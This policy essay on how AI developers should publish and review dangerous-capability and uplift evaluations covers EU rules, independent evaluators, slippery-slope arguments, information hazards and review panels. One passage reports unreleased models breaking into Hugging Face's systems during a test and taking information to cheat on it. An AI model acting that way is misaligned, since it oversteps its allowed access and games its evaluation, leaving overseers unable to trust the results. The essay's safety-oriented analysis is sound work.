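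For uplift trials, reviewers therefore need the developer's records more than they need the model. They should have each participant's score and group, the marking scheme, the finished plans, the conversations with the model and a list of anyone the developer excluded. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio corrected the explanation of Active Site's results, but they needed the participants' notebooks and conversations to do it. They would not have found the mistake by questioning the models.

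The EU Code requires at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but such a small sample can mislead. Suppose the model refused to answer in a fifth of cases and the developer counted these refusals as inability. Five random examples would include no refusals about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), whereas 20 examples would include none only about 1% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it should do so when a developer makes an important claim about what a model is unable to do.

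An evaluator with more access could leak a company's secrets, take knowledge to a competitor or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not remove them. Companies would need staff to run these measures, and many may not have people with the right experience.

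The reviewer must also be independent. A company that chooses its evaluators and can end their access at any time has some power over what they write, even if it never uses that power. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A company that uses no outside evaluator before release must justify this to the AI Office.

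The Code gives evaluators more freedom once a model is on the market. Developers should give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can't delay publication for more than 30 working days except in exceptional cases, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Evaluators have to follow the developer's disclosure procedure, so the developer may well be the first to decide whether a case is exceptional.

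Government reviewers don't depend on a company for their income, and they may know about threats that a company can't discuss with outsiders. But California mostly receives summaries that companies write themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the state's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

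If a government keeps even its conclusions secret, as the US administration has with its testing framework, the public has to trust the government as well as the company. A short public statement would help a great deal without telling an attacker how to do anything. The reviewer could say what they examined, what they asked for but did not get, and whether the unpublished evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

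Such a statement would still not help researchers who want to design a better trial or repeat one with a newer model. They need the methods, which a developer can often publish safely even when it must withhold the participants' work.

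## What does the distinction justify for publication, and what does it not?

Callies distinguishes developing a technology from deploying it in order to answer people who oppose research because of where it may lead. Nobody seems to have applied his two slippery-slope arguments to uplift evaluations, so the versions below are adaptations that Callies might not accept. He considered a single slope, from research to deployment. People who object to published evaluations may have any of three in mind:

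- Testing a dangerous model leads its developer to release it (the release slope).
- Publishing the results leads other people to build or use something similar (the copying slope).
- Publishing a little leads to publishing too much (the disclosure slope).

An answer to one slippery-slope argument may be useless against another. A company that keeps a model off the market has prevented its own development work from leading to release, but a competitor can still read the report and build its own model.

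### Does testing a model lead to its release?

Adapted to the release slope, the decisive argument runs:

1. If a company evaluates a model's dangerous capability, it will release a model with that capability.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against releasing such a model.
3. So the company ought not to carry out the evaluation.

The modest version has "serious" in place of "decisive".

Companies release nearly every capability they develop, but they would release most of them without the test too, so this gives the first premise less support than it seems to. What matters is how the test changes the chance of release, and it can lower that chance. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the results of its cyber tests. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluations to inform decisions about training, deployment and security, so a bad result should be a reason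 not to go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what the models can do before releasing them.

A test can also make a dangerous release more likely, if a reassuring result replaces caution. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models are dangerous. A cautious company that doesn't test its models holds back half of them more or less at random, so it releases 5 dangerous ones. It then starts testing and releases every model that passes. If the test catches 70% of the dangerous models, the company releases only 3 of them, but if it catches 40%, the company releases 6, which is more than it released without testing. Few companies are this cautious, and one that would otherwise have released all 100 models releases fewer dangerous ones with either test.

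Andow fears a process in which serious reasons against deployment have too little influence on the decision. A good evaluation gives those reasons more influence, provided the company has said in advance what result would stop it from deploying.

The second premise treats different kinds of release as one. A decisive reason against releasing a model to the public may not be decisive against giving it to people who defend computer networks, and is even less likely to be decisive against a supervised trial. The company also usually needs the test to find out whether it has such a reason, and Callies makes the same point about research into aerosol injection. Even someone already certain that nobody should release a model of this kind might want the test, because governments need to know which models to stop.

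An objection to releasing a model is therefore not automatically an objection to testing it or reporting the result. The distinction between development and deployment is easier to defend here than in geoengineering, because geoengineering research helps to create the technology, while an evaluation of a finished model mostly measures a capability that already exists.

### Does publication lead others to build or use the capability?

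For the copying slope, the decisive argument becomes:

1. If a company publishes an evaluation of a dangerous capability, other people will build or use that capability.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against their doing so.
3. So the company ought not to publish the evaluation.

Again, the modest version replaces "decisive" with "serious".

The distinction is little help against this argument, because a company controls only its own decisions. South Africa could dismantle its own bomb, but not one that another country had built from South African designs.

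The second premise is also harder to dispute than it was in geoengineering. Callies could say that deploying geoengineering might be wrong now and right later, but nobody expects it to become right for terrorists to have biological weapons. The premise is weaker when the "other people" are rival developers, who might build a similar model and release it with good safeguards. Some copying is even welcome, since other companies can adopt a published evaluation, as *model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out.

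Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise, which has some historical support. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began to develop its own. They also report that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme; neither Japan nor al-Qaeda needed technical details to become interested.

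GPT-2 is a milder example. OpenAI's warning gave two students a reason to publish a copy of the model, whose release OpenAI had tried to delay. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that an attacker could easily make a copy, and that withholding the original was therefore futile.

These cases show that a warning can start a programme, but not how often this happens. After years of headlines about AI and weapons, one more report will often change little. The risk it adds depends on its contents, so the modest argument gives a strong reason to withhold instructions and a weak reason to withhold a headline result. The decisive argument would justify publishing nothing only if publication had no benefits that could outweigh the risk.

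### A report is also a deployment

A finished report that stays inside a company is like a trained model that hasn't been deployed. The company has developed the information, but outsiders can't use it. Showing the report to a government institute or a few vetted researchers is like giving them trusted access to a model. Publishing the report deploys the information to everyone, and most closely resembles releasing a model's weights, since every reader can keep a copy.

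A company therefore can't defend a publication by saying that it has only developed the capability. The model may still be in development, but the company has deployed the report and should defend it as it would a product, by considering who will use it and for what. Most reports are far less dangerous than a set of weights, but the developer loses control of either once it publishes them.

### Does publishing a little lead to publishing too much?

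This could happen by accumulation. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that a single link to an already public hazard seems almost harmless, but that many such links make dangerous details easy for everyone to find. One paragraph of the article omits citations for this reason.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Each piece of information is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most dangerous to publish. Suppose four companies each publish a different quarter of the errors that make a harmful procedure fail. Each can truthfully say that it left out three-quarters of the list, but someone who reads all four reports has the whole list. A company that looks only at its own draft will miss this, so the Frontier Model Forum or a government institute could compare drafts before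 publication.

Critics could also press a developer to publish more and more. They might ask for the control group's score, then the marking scheme, then the list of critical failures, and each request might seem only slightly bolder than the last. But a developer can publish the score and withhold the list without being inconsistent, because the list contains instructions and the score does not.

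There is also little sign that developers are sliding towards excessive openness. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that transparency about the methods behind safety claims has declined. They cite a transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. At present, pressure from critics to publish more looks like a smaller danger than the accumulation of published information, which can happen even if every company publishes very little.

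### What the distinction does not excuse

Keeping a model private doesn't make its answers safe to publish. A reader without access to the model can still follow a working procedure from a participant's conversation. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish distinguish between giving a bad actor an idea and giving details to one who already has the idea. They note that a lack of technical knowledge has often held back weapons programmes, especially poorly funded ones. Before publishing a document, a company should ask how dangerous the document would be if the model didn't exist.

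The distinction is also not a general justification for creating a dangerous capability in order to study it. In 2011, scientists reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus contagious among mammals in a laboratory. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the work, but the virus already existed by then, and some critics thought the scientists should never have made it.

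AI researchers have done something similar on a smaller scale. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to help people prepare defences against such models. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team published its code but at first sent the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked for them. It released those weights to everyone several months later. Grover was weak by today's standards, but the researchers had created the capability themselves, so they couldn't say they were only measuring a danger that already existed.

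Elicitation can come close to this, because it sometimes involves further training. That training is easiest to justify when the developer plans to publish the weights, since attackers could then do the same. It is harder to justify if it goes beyond what any realistic attacker could do. The team should protect the resulting model as carefully as any other dangerous model and delete it when the test is over.

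A model can do harm before anyone decides to deploy it to the public. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and, according to CSIS, took information that helped them cheat on it. A company can use the development-deployment distinction to defend an evaluation only if it also secures the model and the test environment.

Finally, a company can withdraw a model much more easily than a report. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, but people who have read about a method will still know it after the report is taken down. The information may also become more dangerous with time, as the 1918 influenza sequence did when synthetic DNA became cheaper. A company can publish a particular detail later but can't take it back once published, so serious doubt about it is a reason to wait.

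### One study, twelve decisions

Suppose a company runs a trial in which 600 people attempt a harmless stand-in for planning dangerous laboratory work. Half of them use the company's new model without safeguards, and half have only the internet. In the model group, 45% succeed, compared with 30% in the internet group, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 23).

Nearly all the gain comes at one of the task's five steps. Specialists spent two months finding the prompts and extra training that brought out the model's best performance. A few participants strayed from the task and asked about real weapons, and the model answered them.

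The company has to decide separately whether to publish the headline result, the breakdown by step, the elicitation method and the transcripts. Each decision depends partly on what the company does with the model.

| Item | Withheld model | Released model with safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The distinction helps, because readers can't use the model. What decides the rest is whether rivals learn something new | It helps a little, because the public has only the restricted version. What decides is whether the safeguards work | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the warning is more useful to defenders than to attackers |
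| Breakdown by step | It helps a little. What decides is whether an attacker could use the information with other tools | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the safeguards cover that step | It doesn't help. What decides is whether defences outside AI can protect that step |
| Elicitation method | It helps for a while. What decides is how soon outsiders will have a model on which the method works | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the method works on the public version | It doesn't help. What decides is whether attackers would soon find the method themselves |
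| Transcripts | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the text is useful without the model | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the text is useful by itself or shows a way round the safeguards | It doesn't help. What decides is whether the text is useful by itself or shows how to get more from the model |

The distinction most strongly supports publishing the headline result for a withheld model. Readers learn that the model can help people with dangerous work, but they can't use it, and they may benefit from knowing. METR gives the example of unrestricted image generators. If people know that such models can produce convincing fake photographs, they can be suspicious of photographs even while the models remain private.

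Once the company has released the model with safeguards, a single figure can mislead. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both before and after the developer adds safeguards. If a third group in the invented trial had used the public version and 31% had succeeded, that would suggest the safeguards removed most of the uplift for people who did not find a way round them. Readers would still need the 45% figure to see what is at stake if the safeguards fail.

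Attackers can use an open-weights model whether or not the company says anything. The Frontier Model Forum normally wants developers not to name a model with a serious unfixed weakness, but it makes an exception for models that are already public, because outside experts can then help reduce the risk. Before it releases the weights, the company in the invented study should publish the headline result and tell the people who can protect the vulnerable step, such as suppliers who screen orders for dangerous materials. The result may be a good reason not to release the weights.

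The breakdown by step is more sensitive than the headline result, because an attacker can learn from it which steps to ask for help with. If experts already know that a step is difficult, publishing the breakdown reveals little. The company should first share a surprising finding with people who can act on it.

Timing matters most for elicitation. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on some cyber tasks, so a decision to publish the elicitation method could stop being right within six months. The company could follow the Frontier Model Forum's compromise by publishing that elicitation took two months of effort and sharing the method only with other developers and government testers.

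Nobody needs to publish the full transcripts. Reviewers can read them under controlled conditions, and the public can see harmless excerpts. The few conversations about real weapons should stay private whatever happens to the model.

### Who gains more?

For these decisions, Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They oppose treating the choice as openness versus secrecy, since there are many options in between and both extremes can backfire.

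Suppose publishing an elicitation method in full would give defenders 10 units of benefit and attackers 6, a net advantage of 4. If the company instead shared it with a dozen vetted organisations, defenders might gain only 7 units and attackers 0.5, through leaks. The net advantage would be 6.5, so the company should share the method privately even though defenders gain less. Attackers gain nothing from a harmless item, such as the number of people in the trial, so full publication is better.

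A company can also change the balance by what it publishes alongside a finding. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and guidance, and releasing those more widely than the rest. In the invented study, the company could help other developers build classifiers for the vulnerable step without publishing how it made the model perform so well.

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar advice on behalf of an international group of government AI institutes. It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, but adjust the detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. If evaluators can't release a dangerous set of questions, they can describe how they made and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. Readers can then partly judge the test's quality without seeing its most dangerous contents.

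The rule is hard to apply when publishing and withholding each increase a different risk. In the bird flu case, Lewis and colleagues consider threats from nature as well as from people. Publishing the mutations might help someone make a weapon, but withholding them might leave health officials unable to recognise a natural virus that was becoming more contagious.

The rule also leaves out part of the case for publication. If a company has a dangerous model and weak safeguards, secrecy may keep information from attackers, but it also keeps it from people who would make the company improve. Crawford and colleagues count this among the risks of secrecy and give an example from the early 1970s. A graduate student mentioned that her laboratory planned to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard this and warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, that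 it might be dangerous. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the risks before that conversation. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore has to weigh what attackers would gain against both the help to defenders and the value of outsiders noticing the developer's own mistakes.

### Do headline results feed a race?

Some critics would object even to the first cell of the table, because publishing a headline result may make rivals hurry. The worry is realistic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can slow down safely on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the industry.

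Governments need evidence before they can impose restraint. If companies kept every alarming result private, governments and voters would see only the new products and their benefits, and the race would probably continue. Rivals, however, have many other ways to tell that they are behind, including product launches, ordinary benchmarks and conversations with customers.

The objection is strongest in the months before a release, when a result may reveal a lead that nobody outside the company knew about. This is a reason for the company to tell the government first, and perhaps to announce only that the model has crossed a threshold.

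### Can anyone check the warning?

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that partial disclosure lets a company frighten people without proving anything. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a cybersecurity expert who suspected hype because Anthropic had announced a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggests discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone has independently verified them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

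A case from biology shows that the complaint is serious. In 2013, scientists described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first team had thought and that antitoxins worked better against it. The secrecy had delayed the discovery of these mistakes, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing the risk.

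The remedy was to share samples with other laboratories, and the same approach can work for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also noted that the test systems lacked many of the defences found in real ones. Scientific American concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied. Outsiders could establish this without Anthropic releasing the model, and Newport's near-total discount of Anthropic's claims would have been a mistake.

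Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for claims about AI safety, including claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Researchers should publish the evidence if that is safe, and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If confidential review is also impossible, they should make a weaker claim. A company that lets nobody examine its transcripts could still say that an internal test had worried it, but could not present the test as proof that the model had crossed a threshold.

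Their proposal applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, so it doesn't restrict what companies write in their system cards. Journalists and governments could still apply the same rule when they read system cards.

Outside review also helps the public more if the reviewers can report what they found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several arrangements for evaluators who work inside a company. If the evaluators publish nothing, companies may be more willing to let them in, but the public gains no accountability. If they announce only that a review took place, readers still can't tell whether the company fixed the problems. Another option gives the company a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text. This looks best for alarming claims, because the company can protect dangerous details but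 cannot make an unwelcome conclusion vague.

### How can a slope be made less slippery?

Callies's proposals for regulating geoengineering research would also help with evaluations, although he did not design them for this.

Callies wants an approval panel modelled on the stage gates that the World Health Organization recommended for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. Britain used a stage gate for SPICE, a project that planned to test part of a system for spraying particles into the stratosphere. In 2011, a panel postponed the field test because the team had not done enough to consult the public and discuss the possible impacts. The team cancelled the test the following year, citing a lack of rules for such research and an investigator's patent application. The stage gate gave people time to discover a conflict of interest, and the project did not move on towards deployment.

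An AI company could require a review before it trains a model to be more dangerous for a test, gives trusted users access, releases the model generally, or publishes its weights. The evaluation report should get a separate review, because a good reason to withhold a model may also be a reason to publish what the evaluation found.

Callies notes that the panel could decide by a simple majority, a larger majority or unanimously. Suppose five members each have an independent 80% chance of approving a proposal. A simple majority would approve it 94% of the time, but all five would agree only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Requiring unanimity is sensible for publishing weights, because nobody can undo it, but not for publishing a control group's average score, because one cautious or self-interested member could keep a harmless fact secret. Whoever wants to withhold a harmless item should have to justify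 doing so.

Callies takes his proposal for opposing blue and red research teams from David Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan. AI companies already use red teams to attack their models, and could also ask one to attack a draft report. The team would get the draft and the best available open-weight model, and would try a harmless version of the dangerous task. A second team would try the same task without the draft. If the first team did clearly better, the company would know that the draft itself had helped, and could find out which paragraph was responsible. A test with small teams could easily miss a modest effect, so a null result would not prove that the report was safe.

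Callies favours a formal role for the public, which could mean comment periods like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, or public bodies that take part in the decision. Consultation can also serve researchers' interests. Frumhoff and Stephens, in *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise*, warned that experiments without it could provoke opposition, including from the vulnerable communities the research is meant to help. After Harvard's planned test flight in Sweden was cancelled, the researchers supported suspending flights to allow time for consultation, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Even Research Into Tinkering With the Sky to Fight Climate Change*.

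The public can't vote on whether to publish a dangerous protocol, because voters would have to see it first. But before a trial starts, people could comment on how much uplift should stop a release, which results the company must publish and who should review the rest. They could do this only if companies published enough about earlier trials for outsiders to know what such trials can show.
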